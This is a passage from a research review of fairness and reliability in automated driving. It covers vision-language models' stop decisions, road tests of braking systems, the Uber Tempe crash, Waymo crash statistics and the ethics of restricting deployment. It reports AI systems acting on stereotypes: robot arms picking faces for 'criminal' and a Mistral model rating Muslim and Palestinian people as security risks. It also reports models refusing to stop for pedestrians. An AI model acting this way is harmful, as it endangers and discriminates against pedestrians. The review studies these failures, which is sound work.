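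None of FairYield's models had special training for driving. Such training might reduce the gaps, but it may not make a model better at every road-related task. *From Steering to Pedalling* reports that several driving-specialised models did worse than strong general ones on questions from a cyclist's point of view. That is a harsh test for models trained on a driver's view, but a car that shares the road with cyclists needs to predict what they are likely to do.

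### Comparing a model with its own guesses

Changing one fact about a person is much harder in a photograph than in text, so for the image test, Yoldas and colleagues compared each vision-language model's decisions with its own guesses about the pedestrian.

The researchers first asked the model whether the pedestrian intended to cross, and whether stopping was necessary and sufficient for a safe crossing. They kept only the images for which it answered "yes" to every question. In separate prompts, they then asked whether the car should stop and what the person's sex, skin tone, religion and other characteristics were. GPT-4o refused to guess these characteristics, so they had to leave it out.

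| Model | Median stop rate | Stop rate by the model's own guess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | female 35%, male 28% |
| SPHINX | 15% | Black 20%, White 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | fair skin 7%, dark skin 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | Indian 50%, most other ethnicities below 4% |

The low medians are more alarming than the gaps. After accepting that the car needed to stop, each model still chose not to stop in at least 70% of cases, and LLaVA-NeXT did so almost every time. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability in driving assistants, where small changes to the input produced different answers and sometimes near-random guesses. Developers could not use a model this inconsistent to decide when to brake, regardless of how fair it is.

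The gaps are hard to interpret. A model might be more likely to guess "dark skin" when the image is dark, and a dark image also makes it harder to see what the pedestrian is doing. Lighting could then produce the association even if skin tone had no influence on the decision. The researchers acknowledge that scene context can affect this test, and that it measures only how often a model yields when it *predicts* that someone belongs to a group. LLaVA-NeXT's 50% for people it took to be Indian would also mean little if there were only a few of them.

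The models also differ in whom they favour. The researchers emphasise that Qwen-2.5-VL resembles human drivers in the American studies, and say its stop rate rose as skin got lighter, although the rate for "brown" skin (6%) was higher than for "medium". SPHINX yielded twice as often to people it classified as Black as to people it classified as White. The evidence that vision-language models have inherited the particular bias of human drivers therefore consists of one model's results in the weaker of the two tests.

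### Why a poor image favours what the model expects

At night or in rain, a model has less to go on, so its expectations matter more. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner would combine the two:

odds after seeing the image = odds before × strength of the image evidence

Suppose a model has learned from similar scenes that the probability of a pedestrian at a certain spot is 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9. In daylight, the image might be 50 times as likely with a pedestrian there as without one. In the dark, with a wet lens, it might be only twice as likely.

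- clear image: 1/9 × 50 ≈ 5.6, which is a probability of 5.6/6.6 ≈ 0.85
- poor image: 1/9 × 2 ≈ 0.22, which is a probability of 0.22/1.22 ≈ 0.18

The person is present in both cases, and the model's prior probability for a pedestrian is the same; only the evidence is weaker. The evidence must favor "pedestrian" by more than 9 to 1 before it becomes the more probable answer.

A model needs stronger evidence to identify someone as a member of a rarer group. In the European audit of driving datasets, about 1% of the labelled people were children. A model that had learned this proportion would start with odds of 1 to 99 that a given pedestrian is a child. Evidence 50 times as likely to be seen with a child as with an adult would raise the probability only to 34%.

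Using expectations in this way is rational if they suit the street and the car takes account of the remaining doubt. Expectations learned from web text or from another country's roads may not suit the street. Forcing a one-word answer removes the doubt, since an 18% chance of a pedestrian becomes "no".

Neural networks don't necessarily follow Bayes' rule when a picture of a person is unclear. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested models on more than 800 generated images of people at work whose gender was impossible to see. When asked what the person was doing, most of the models wrote "the person". When told to guess male or female, they mostly chose "male". Qwen-2.5-VL, one of the models in FairYield, guessed "male" for 88% of the hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

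When an image was unclear, the models used a learned default, but not the one that employment statistics would suggest. For some occupations, such as babysitting, Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that the models' internal embeddings leaned towards "female" while their answers were "male". A developer can't predict a model's default from facts about the world, or even from its embeddings.

### Driving questions without the picture

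In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) measured how much driving models depend on the image. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions about road scenes. They gave 12 vision-language models the original images, versions degraded in 15 ways, such as by darkness, rain or motion blur, and plain black images.

The table gives accuracy on three-choice questions about what a particular road user was doing. Random guessing would score about 33%, and people scored 93.3% with the original images.

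| Model | Original image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

Four of the models did about as well without seeing anything, partly because of what the questions reveal. Each question states which camera recorded the object and where the object was in the frame, so a model can guess, for example, that a car straight ahead is going ahead. In the dataset behind DriveBench, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own movement were "going straight", so a model trained on it could do well by memorising that answer. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for their own test, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" for every kind of damaged image.

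Damaged images lowered people's scores much more than models' scores. On questions about the car's own behaviour, scored out of 100, people fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o fell from 45.4 to 44.3. GPT-4o scored 50.0 with black images, so its small drop more likely reflects little use of the images than robustness.

In DriveBench, expectations seem to have determined several models' answers even when the image was good. The benchmark therefore doesn't quite demonstrate the shift in the Bayes example, where a good image outweighs the expectation but a poor one doesn't.

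When the researchers mentioned the damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 13 percentage points for dark images and LLaVA-NeXT's by almost 21, because the models began to reply that they couldn't tell. A multiple-choice test counts that reply as wrong. In a car, it would be far more useful than a confident guess, as long as the planner responded by slowing down, but the models rarely gave it unless the question mentioned the damage.

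Other tests suggest that the stronger models do use the image, at least roughly. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on driving in different regions, found that the three strongest models it tested lost 11 to 17 points without the image but only 1 to 4 points when it was blurred. They apparently used the general layout of the scene and little of the detail that blurring removes, such as a pedestrian's outline.

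On the same benchmark, LLaVA-1.6, another name for LLaVA-NeXT, did about equally well with and without the image, but in DriveBench it lost 20.5 points. How much a model relies on the image evidently depends on the question, so a good result on one set of questions doesn't guarantee one on another.

### Clear pictures of unusual things

Expectations can also override a perfectly clear image, as Vo and colleagues found using altered pictures. Five leading models of 2025 had to count details such as the legs of a five-legged puma or the stripes on a four-striped Adidas shoe. All five scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been correct for the ordinary version. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%.

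The models' image networks had mostly encoded the change. A simple classifier trained on the output of such networks recovered the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. The language model seems to have overridden this information when it produced an answer. Asking the models to double-check barely helped. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, presumably because the image then contained fewer cues to the usual case.

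Bayes' rule makes this failure somewhat more understandable. If the classifier is right about 95% of the time whatever the picture shows, its report of a five-legged puma favors five legs over four by about 20 to 1. Someone who had seen thousands of four-legged pumas for each five-legged one would need much stronger evidence to conclude that the puma had five legs. Because the test contains only abnormal animals, this reasonable expectation leads to wrong answers.

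Roads do contain rare things that matter, such as a person lying in a lane or a wheelchair user travelling backwards. Vo and colleagues also found that larger versions of Qwen-2.5-VL did worse than smaller ones, so a larger model won't necessarily handle rare cases better, even though size helped with ordinary driving decisions in Drive-P2D. Their pictures contained logos, animals and board games, so the 17% figure is not an estimate of how a driving model would handle an unusual pedestrian.

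### Robots that choose between people

Biased associations have already affected the actions of other machines, at least in simulation. *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) tested a published method for controlling a robot arm. The method used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, with its original weights frozen. In each trial, two blocks lay on a table, each with a photograph of a different person's face, and the arm received a command such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". The researchers ran 1.3 million trials with 62 commands.

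The arm packed blocks with men's faces in about 50% of trials and blocks with women's faces in about 40%. Groups were defined by race and sex, and 27 of the 28 pairs of groups differed significantly. Compared with the neutral command "person block", the arm chose Black men about 10% more often for "criminal" and Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor". It chose women less often for "doctor", and Black and Latina women more often for "homemaker".

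Nobody can tell from a face whether someone is a doctor or a criminal, so the arm should have done nothing in response to these commands. It did nothing in only a third of trials. Hundt and colleagues concluded that developers should pause or rework methods that act out stereotypes.

The experiment is relevant to cars because it shows that associations in a frozen pretrained network can pass through a control system and change what a machine does, which the fine-tuning experiments on classifiers could not show. The relevance is limited because the commands were worded in a way that strongly encouraged stereotyping, and cars don't receive commands like "stop for the doctor." The arm also picked women less often across all the commands taken together, which is a better parallel to driving because it isn't tied to a particular command.

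*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) is closer to FairYield's text test, and the two projects have a researcher in common. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model descriptions of people and compared the probabilities of different robot actions. The Mistral model gave a probability of at least 0.7 to treating Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people as a high security risk. In FairYield, a model of the same family and size stopped for nearly everyone, which is another reason not to read a high stop rate as a lack of bias.

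The direction of the bias also changed with the task, so a single "disability bias" score would have hidden it. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as factory workmates. As a rescue robot, it gave low priority to people described as white, able-bodied or "normal", which in effect favoured disabled people.

### Removing the words

If a description of the pedestrian changes the decision, the simplest remedy is to delete the description. In driving systems where one model describes the scene and another decides what to do, a filter between them could remove words such as "woman" or "elderly". FairYield reports that Qwen-3-VL mentioned that the pedestrian was male 203 times and female 55 times while describing 3,346 images, even though the prompt told it not to use other words for pedestrians.

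Yoldas and colleagues suggest such filtering but didn't test it in a working system. Their unaltered descriptions indicate what effect it might have, since the researchers had already removed gender from them by hand. Qwen-3 stopped in 92% of those scenes, more often than when the descriptions included the pedestrian's gender. But Mistral stopped less often without this information, so the same filter would make it slightly less cautious. Developers would have to check the effect on each model.

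Filtering also has limits that checking would not remove. Words such as "skirt" and "beard" can reveal what the filter deleted. Some personal details are also useful for driving, such as whether a pedestrian is a child who might run or a wheelchair user who needs more time at a kerb. A sensible filter would delete religion and ethnicity, which have no bearing on how to drive, and keep facts about movement and vulnerability, but the model could still misuse those facts, as Qwen-3 may have done with "paralysed". When a single model takes in the image and makes the decision, there are no words to delete. The researchers propose adjusting such a model's internal activity instead, but they haven't tried this either.

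No one has shown that these gaps would persist in a moving car, either. FairYield asks for one decision about one moment, whereas a car makes new decisions many times a second. A model that answers "no" at 30 metres might answer "yes" at 15, so the car would stop late rather than not at all. *ICR-Drive* (2026) argues for testing language-driven cars in a simulator that responds to their actions, because mistakes can build up over time in ways that separate questions can't reveal. The other networks and sensors in a production system might also correct a wrong decision.

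If a planner used probabilities instead of one-word answers, its designers would need to know whether a pedestrian is present in about 18% of the cases where the model gives an 18% chance of one. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that researchers have largely neglected this question for damaged images.

The most useful missing experiment would combine FairYield with DriveBench. Researchers could edit a street image so that only the pedestrian's skin tone, age or clothing changes, darken both versions in steps, and record the model's probability of stopping at each brightness level. If models rely more on learned associations when images are poor, the gap in stopping probability between the two pedestrians should at first grow as the images darken.

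## Evidence from vehicles and drivers on the road

Benchmarks test a model's bounding boxes or written answers, but a pedestrian's safety depends on whether the car stops. Researchers can study this by testing cars on a closed track, reconstructing a crash from a car's logs, or comparing crash rates over millions of miles.

### Reflective clothing on the test track

Many ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the car detects a pedestrian ahead and the driver doesn't react. Like self-driving cars, these cars have to detect pedestrians, and anyone can buy one and test it.

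Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 car models for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. Each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark. The dummy wore black, black with a reflective jacket, black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white. The researchers lit the crossing at 0, 10 or 20 lux. Federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

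The table, based on IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the average speed reduction with low-beam headlights. A value of 100% means the car always stopped in time.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
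| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the CX-5 in 88%. The Forester's one hit was 2% of its runs, so it must have made about 50 runs, or roughly four for each combination of clothing and light. With so few runs per combination, small differences in the table may be due to chance. The result for reflective strips almost certainly isn't, because neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed in any of those runs.

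Kidd explains that strips on the joints help drivers quickly recognise a person's movement, but two of the three cars responded less well to the dummy when it wore these strips. Extra street lighting did not reliably help. It improved the Mazda's response when the dummy wore black, but the Honda slowed less for the dummy in white at 20 lux than at 10 lux.

IIHS had earlier rated the CR-V "advanced" and the Forester "superior" for avoiding pedestrians at night. The adult and child dummies in its standard test wear a black shirt and blue trousers, so a good rating is weak evidence of how a car will respond to someone dressed differently. IIHS has found that these braking systems reduce real-world pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

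The American Automobile Association also got mixed results with high-visibility clothing when it tested four cars at 25 mph, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

### ADAC's six cars

The German motor club ADAC found the same weakness in newer cars in October 2026. It tested six models in darkness, loosely following the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that publishes safety ratings for new cars. The models were the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra (Hesse, 2026, *ADAC-Studie*).

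| Dummy | Clothing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | ordinary high-visibility vest | all six cars avoided a collision |
| Adult | standard reflective workwear | almost all reacted too late or not at all |
| Child | dark clothing | all six detected the child |
| Child | reflective clothing and a school bag | almost all failed |

Only the Mercedes detected a child in reflective clothing who ran into the road from behind a parked car. Auto24's *Системы экстренного торможения не видят людей в светоотражающей одежде* (2026) reports that reflectors low on the body caused the detection failures. This fits the American results, in which the Honda and the Mazda both failed with reflective strips on the limbs, but only the Honda failed with a reflective jacket.

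All six cars in ADAC's test detected the child dummy in dark clothing, even though the research detectors missed many more children than adults. These results are compatible because ADAC used a dummy, whereas the research detectors had to find hundreds of different children in ordinary street scenes. ADAC also chose a separate reference speed for each car, which is why Hesse warns against comparing the cars directly. If it chose speeds at which each car could handle a standard dummy, that choice partly explains the good results with dark clothing.

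Manufacturers also have little incentive to prepare for variations in clothing. According to WinFuture's *ADAC schlägt Alarm* (2026), Euro NCAP has tested emergency braking at night since 2016 but has not varied the clothing, and no law requires such a test.

ADAC still strongly advises pedestrians to wear reflective clothing. WinFuture cites police figures that drivers often see a person in dark clothes only from 25 metres away, but can see reflective material from up to 140 metres. At 50 km/h, reflective material can give a driver about 10 seconds before reaching the pedestrian, instead of less than 2. It would be a mistake for pedestrians to give up that extra time to suit a braking system, especially since many cars don't have one.

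### Data, sensors or software

A failure like this could start in the camera. Reflective material sends headlight beams back towards the car, which could overexpose part of the image and leave the rest of the person almost black. Or the training data might have contained few people in reflective workwear at night, so the network could have learned that bright stripes in the dark belong to signs and barriers. The network might also detect the person correctly, but a later rule might discard the detection, perhaps because developers wanted to stop the car from braking for reflective posts.

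An observer at a test track can't tell these faults apart, because in each case the car fails to slow down. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection algorithms too brittle, and IIHS says the cause is not clear.

ADAC suspects that the software misclassifies people, and thinks the sensors are less likely to be the problem. The same sensors detected a child in dark clothing, which makes this plausible but doesn't rule out overexposure, since that would occur only with reflective clothing. "Software" also includes the trained network, so the misclassifications could come from gaps in the training data. Hesse and Auto24 report that updates might fix many of the problems. An update can contain a new rule or a network retrained on new pictures, so even if it worked, outsiders couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

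A manufacturer could find out by working through the stages in order:

1. Check whether the person is clearly visible in the raw camera image. If not, the sensor or its exposure settings are at least part of the problem.
2. If the person is visible, check whether the network drew a box. If it did, something later in the software failed to act on it.
3. If there is no box, retrain the network with more pictures of people in reflective clothing and change nothing else. If it then finds them, missing data was probably a cause.

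Until someone does this, the track tests are evidence of unequal protection but not of dataset bias. The people most affected are road workers, rescue crews and children with reflective school bags, whichever part of the car is responsible.

### The crash in Tempe

Investigators can learn much more about a crash when they have the car's internal logs. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software had done and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

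The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was nearly 110 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between along the next lane and stationary |
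| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its previous movement and a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk.

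Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's previous movement. It therefore lost the evidence that the woman was walking across the road, and treated her as either a stationary object or one travelling along the next lane, neither of which required braking.

The car predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had also programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second because the company was concerned about false alarms. After that second, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits, and its design did not allow it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It began to slow gradually and hit her at 39 mph.

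An earlier prediction could have prevented this. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Starting at 44.6 mph, it would have travelled about 26 metres in that time and another 16 metres before stopping, or 42 metres in all. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still about 48 metres away. If the software had correctly predicted her path even then, the car would have had just enough room to stop.

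Fortune (2019) quoted the NTSB as finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report is slightly more favourable to Uber. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian and observed them moving that way, but it never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

The rule about crosswalks was a design assumption rather than dataset bias. Thousands more pictures of people crossing between junctions could have improved the classifications, but they would not have changed the rule or stopped the software from discarding an object's history when its classification changed. Uber later changed the software to keep that history. This helps even when the label is wrong, because an object moving towards the car's lane will probably keep moving that way whatever it is.

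Dataset bias may also have contributed, since people pushing bicycles at night are probably rare in training images. But that would explain only why the software assigned the wrong labels, not how it used them.

The assumption did not suit this road. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away, and a brick pattern on the central strip looked like a path, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there. After the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians on this stretch in a day, though a nearby musical event probably raised the number. If a car's software accounts for pedestrians only at crosswalks, people who walk where crosswalks are far apart bear more of the risk.

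The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause of the crash. She had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB listed Uber's poor management of safety risks, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce the impact.

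### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

One crash can show how a failure causes harm, but not how often. The best public figures on frequency come from Waymo (2026), which compared its cars with human drivers over more than 220 million miles, up to the end of March 2026, in five of the areas where it operates. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any reported injury. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to Quartz (2026).

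An earlier Waymo paper, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found a 92% reduction for pedestrians over 56.7 million miles. The result has hardly changed since then, while the mileage has almost quadrupled.

Waymo includes only miles with nobody driving, and compares its crash rate with a benchmark for human drivers on surface streets. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The calculation is

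reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes / crashes expected from human drivers over the same miles)

An older edition of Waymo's figures reported 93% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, or 87 fewer. Human drivers would therefore have had about 94 such crashes (87 / 0.93), and Waymo had about 7. Chance could easily have changed such a small count, but not by enough to change the conclusion. If the human benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 97%.

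The human benchmark is harder to judge than the number of crashes. Waymo has to report its crashes to federal safety authorities, but it makes the comparison with human drivers itself. Quartz says those drivers travelled "identical routes", but Waymo says only that they drove in the same areas over the same period. If Waymo's cars used quieter streets within those areas, the comparison would overstate their safety. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Still, if the cars were no safer for pedestrians, it would take a very large mismatch to produce a 93% reduction.

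These results don't refute the track tests. Waymo's cars have lidar and far more computing power than a family car with emergency braking, so Waymo's good record is little reassurance about the family car.

### Who the crash totals leave out

Waymo breaks down its headline comparisons by city, level of injury, and whether the people involved were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, but not by pedestrians' age, skin tone or disability. Waymo (2025) lists public files for download, including one that gives the federal report identifier for each crash. Researchers could use these to look for more detail about the people who were hurt.

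They would have few crashes to compare, though. If 5% of the 94 crashes expected from human drivers injured a child, that would be about five crashes. Perhaps none of Waymo's seven crashes injured a child, which would be an excellent result, or perhaps all seven did, which would make its cars more dangerous to children than human drivers are. The overall reduction in crashes would be 93% in both cases.

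Deaths are even less informative. Children were 172 of the 7,080 pedestrians killed on US roads in 2024, or about 2.4%. That share depends partly on how often children walk near fast traffic, particularly at night, so it doesn't show that drivers are especially good at avoiding them. Because the share is so small, almost any total for pedestrian deaths mainly describes adults. A car could become much safer for pedestrians overall without becoming safer for children, and the total would barely show that children hadn't benefited.

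A company with its own fleet has much better data in its driving logs than in its crash record. Its cars encounter pedestrians constantly, so it could compare how early they detect and brake for children and adults in similar positions, without waiting for anyone to be hurt. This would require reliable labels for age or disability, but the company could label a sample by hand from close-range frames, where the person is clear, and then examine the earlier frames of the same person.

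### How human drivers treat pedestrians

A biased car might still be fairer than the drivers it replaces, so a comparison also needs a measure of human bias. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) measured it in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* by having three Black and three White men take turns trying to cross at a marked crosswalk without traffic lights in Portland, Oregon. The Black men waited 32% longer than the White men, and twice as many cars passed them before one stopped.

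The researchers controlled who crossed and where, so differences between neighbourhoods can't explain the result. The experiment's main weakness is that it used only six pedestrians, so drivers could have responded to something else about one of them, such as how confidently he approached the kerb. All six were men using the same crosswalk, so 32% is not an estimate for American drivers in general.

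Goddard and colleagues' result can't be compared with Waymo's 93% either, because they measured how long pedestrians waited, whereas Waymo counts injuries. A robotaxi could regularly make Black pedestrians wait longer and still have a perfect crash record. FairYield can't fill this gap, because it tested only language models' answers, not how cars behave.

Repeating the Portland experiment in a city with many robotaxis would allow a direct comparison between robotaxis and human drivers. The same people could approach the same crosswalk while observers recorded whether each kind of vehicle yielded. Researchers could include wheelchair users and people with white canes, and vary clothing and time of day. The study would need more than six pedestrians, and a way for them to show that they intend to cross without stepping in front of a car that might not stop.

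Such an experiment could also help to answer disabled campaigners who have raised concerns about the trials of self-driving cars in London. Their concerns don't establish that the cars there have treated disabled people worse. But American crash totals that don't identify disabled pedestrians can't settle the matter either, and Waymo collected its figures on streets that differ from London's. The operators could test their cars with disabled people on a closed track before relying on public roads to reveal a problem.

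## The ethical case for restricting deployment, and the objections

One way to restrict deployment would be to require operators to test their cars with disabled people on a closed track before the cars use public roads. An argument for one restriction may not support another.

- A data ban would keep a particular dataset or pretrained model out of vehicles, however well the finished car performed.
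- A research-only licence lets people study a dataset or model but not build products with it. The owner of the rights imposes it and can sell exceptions.
- A release test by group would let companies use any data, provided they first showed that the car detects and stops for children, wheelchair users and other groups.
- Monitoring after release would let the car drive, but the company would have to report how it performs for each group, and repair or withdraw it if it did badly for one of them.

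Data bans and research-only licences control what goes into a car's software, while tests and monitoring control how the car behaves. The transfer experiments are a reason to prefer controls on behaviour, because the choice of fine-tuning images often mattered more than the choice of pretrained network.

### Risks that pedestrians did not accept

Someone who rides in a robotaxi has chosen to do so. A person crossing in front of it has made no such choice. The argument from consent has four premises:

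1. An automated car exposes pedestrians to some risk of injury.
2. Those pedestrians have not agreed to the risk.
3. Anyone who imposes a risk on people without their agreement should first take reasonable steps to measure and reduce it.
4. Checking whether the car misses some groups of pedestrians more often than others is a reasonable step.

If all four premises are true, companies should make this check before release. The second premise matters less than it seems, because pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, and if their consent were necessary, nobody could drive. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is hard to reject. That premise supports testing before release but not banning data, since a company can measure and reduce a risk without giving up any particular dataset.

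In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. One rule is that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. The commission wrote this rule for unavoidable crashes, so it applies only loosely to training data, but the concern for bystanders is the same.

A car that never crashes could still make crossing the road more dangerous for the people it yields to less often. Yoldas and colleagues found that language models yielded less often to some pedestrians, and they point out that people who have to wait longer may grow impatient and take more risks when they cross.

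Delaying deployment also has victims. Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people compare automated cars with an ideal driver, whom they imagine to be themselves, while accepting about 115 deaths a day in American crashes involving human drivers. Slotkin cites Waymo's crash record as evidence that automated cars would save lives, and blames this double standard for slowing their adoption.

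Slotkin is right that the comparison should be with real drivers, but 115 deaths a day is a poor measure of the harm from delaying one company. Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year, so 115 deaths a day is about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the 220 million miles in Waymo's record. Delaying a fleet of that size by a few months would probably lead to very few additional deaths and a larger number of injuries. The harm would be far greater for a fleet that replaced a large share of human driving.

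A test is worth the delay if

p × h × T > s × d

where p is the chance that the test reveals a serious flaw, h is the number of extra injuries the flaw would cause each month, T is the number of months it would otherwise go unnoticed, s is the number of injuries the car would prevent each month, and d is the delay in months.

Suppose the car would prevent eight injuries a month and the test delays deployment by three months, so 24 injuries happen that the car would have prevented. If the flaw would cause two extra injuries a month for five years, finding it prevents 120. The test is then worthwhile if the chance of such a flaw is above 24/120, or 20%. If the company can run most of the test on footage it already has and delay deployment by only two weeks, a chance of a little over 3% is enough to justify the test.

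This optimistically assumes that the company can fix the flaw without further delay. Even so, Slotkin's objection is much weaker against a short test than against an open-ended ban, where d has no limit.

### Risks that fall unequally

In the largest comparison by age, research detectors missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults. If the detectors in cars have the same gap, children bear more of the risk of a service that mostly benefits other people. That seems unfair if the company could reduce the gap at a reasonable cost.

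The weak point in the case for a ban is its unproven assumption about how well production cars detect children. All six cars in ADAC's test detected a child dummy in dark clothing, but nobody outside the companies knows how often production cars miss real children. This uncertainty is a good reason to test how well cars detect different groups of pedestrians, but not to ban the cars.

The main objection is that human drivers are biased too. In the Portland experiment, for example, drivers made Black pedestrians wait longer than White ones. Rejecting an autonomous car because it treats one group worse could leave that group with human drivers who treat it even worse.

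This is a convincing reply to anyone who demands perfect equality, but it doesn't justify releasing a car that is safer than human drivers on average yet more dangerous to one group.

### Two groups and two systems

Suppose human drivers in a city injure 10 pedestrians a month in each of two groups. The groups are the same size and spend equal time on the streets, so equal numbers of injuries mean equal risk. Two automated systems could replace the human drivers.

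| Driver | First group | Second group | Total | Fewer injuries than humans in total? | Equal risk? | Neither group worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 10 | 20 | – | yes | – |
| System A | 4 | 8 | 12 | yes | no | yes |
| System B | 4 | 12 | 16 | yes | no | no |

A rule on total harm allows both systems and favours A. It allows B because, with B, six fewer injuries in the first group outweigh two more in the second.

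A rule requiring equal risk forbids both A and B, because the second group's risk is twice the first's under A and three times the first's under B. Applied strictly, the rule would keep human drivers, who injure more people in both groups than A does. A company could also satisfy it by making A worse for the first group until it caused eight injuries in each, which would help nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it seems decisive against using equal risk as the only rule. A company can still use the size of the gap to decide where to look for improvements.

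A rule that nobody be made worse off allows A and forbids B. Applied to groups, the rule reflects what seems wrong with B, which is that it makes the first group safer by making the second group less safe.

If both systems are available, every rule that allows either of them allows A, and B has no advantage. The choice is harder if only B is ready. Suppose A will take another six months, and releasing B in the meantime would prevent 36 injuries in the first group but cause 12 extra ones in the second. Someone who cares only about the total would release B, because there would be 24 fewer injuries overall. Someone who thinks the second group has a claim not to be put in more danger would wait, or look for a limited release. For example, if all of B's extra injuries happened after dark, the company could run it only by day.

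Whether a system satisfies the "nobody worse off" rule depends on how people are divided into groups. System A reduces injuries in the second group from 10 to 8, but within that group, injuries to wheelchair users might rise from 1 to 3. With enough subdivisions, almost any new system would make some group worse off. The rule also can't protect every individual, because the 8 people System A injures may not be among the 10 whom human drivers would have injured.

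Injury counts alone would rarely show whether a system breaks the rule. The 95% margin of error on the difference between 10 and 12 injuries is about 1.96 × √(10 + 12) ≈ 9, so a difference of two could easily be chance. Human drivers would have to injure about 210 people in the second group, and B about 250, before a 20% increase exceeded the margin. Waiting for that many injuries would defeat the purpose of the rule, so a regulator would have to use earlier signs, such as how soon each system detects people and starts to brake.

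Existing codes and laws are closest to the rule on total harm. The German commission's rules allow approval of automated driving only if it reduces harm compared with human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. System B would meet that condition. The commission also prohibited distinguishing between people by age, sex or physical condition when a crash is unavoidable, and weighing victims against one another. These prohibitions would apply to a car programmed to hit an old person instead of a young one, but it is less clear that they apply to a car that detects some people less often than others.

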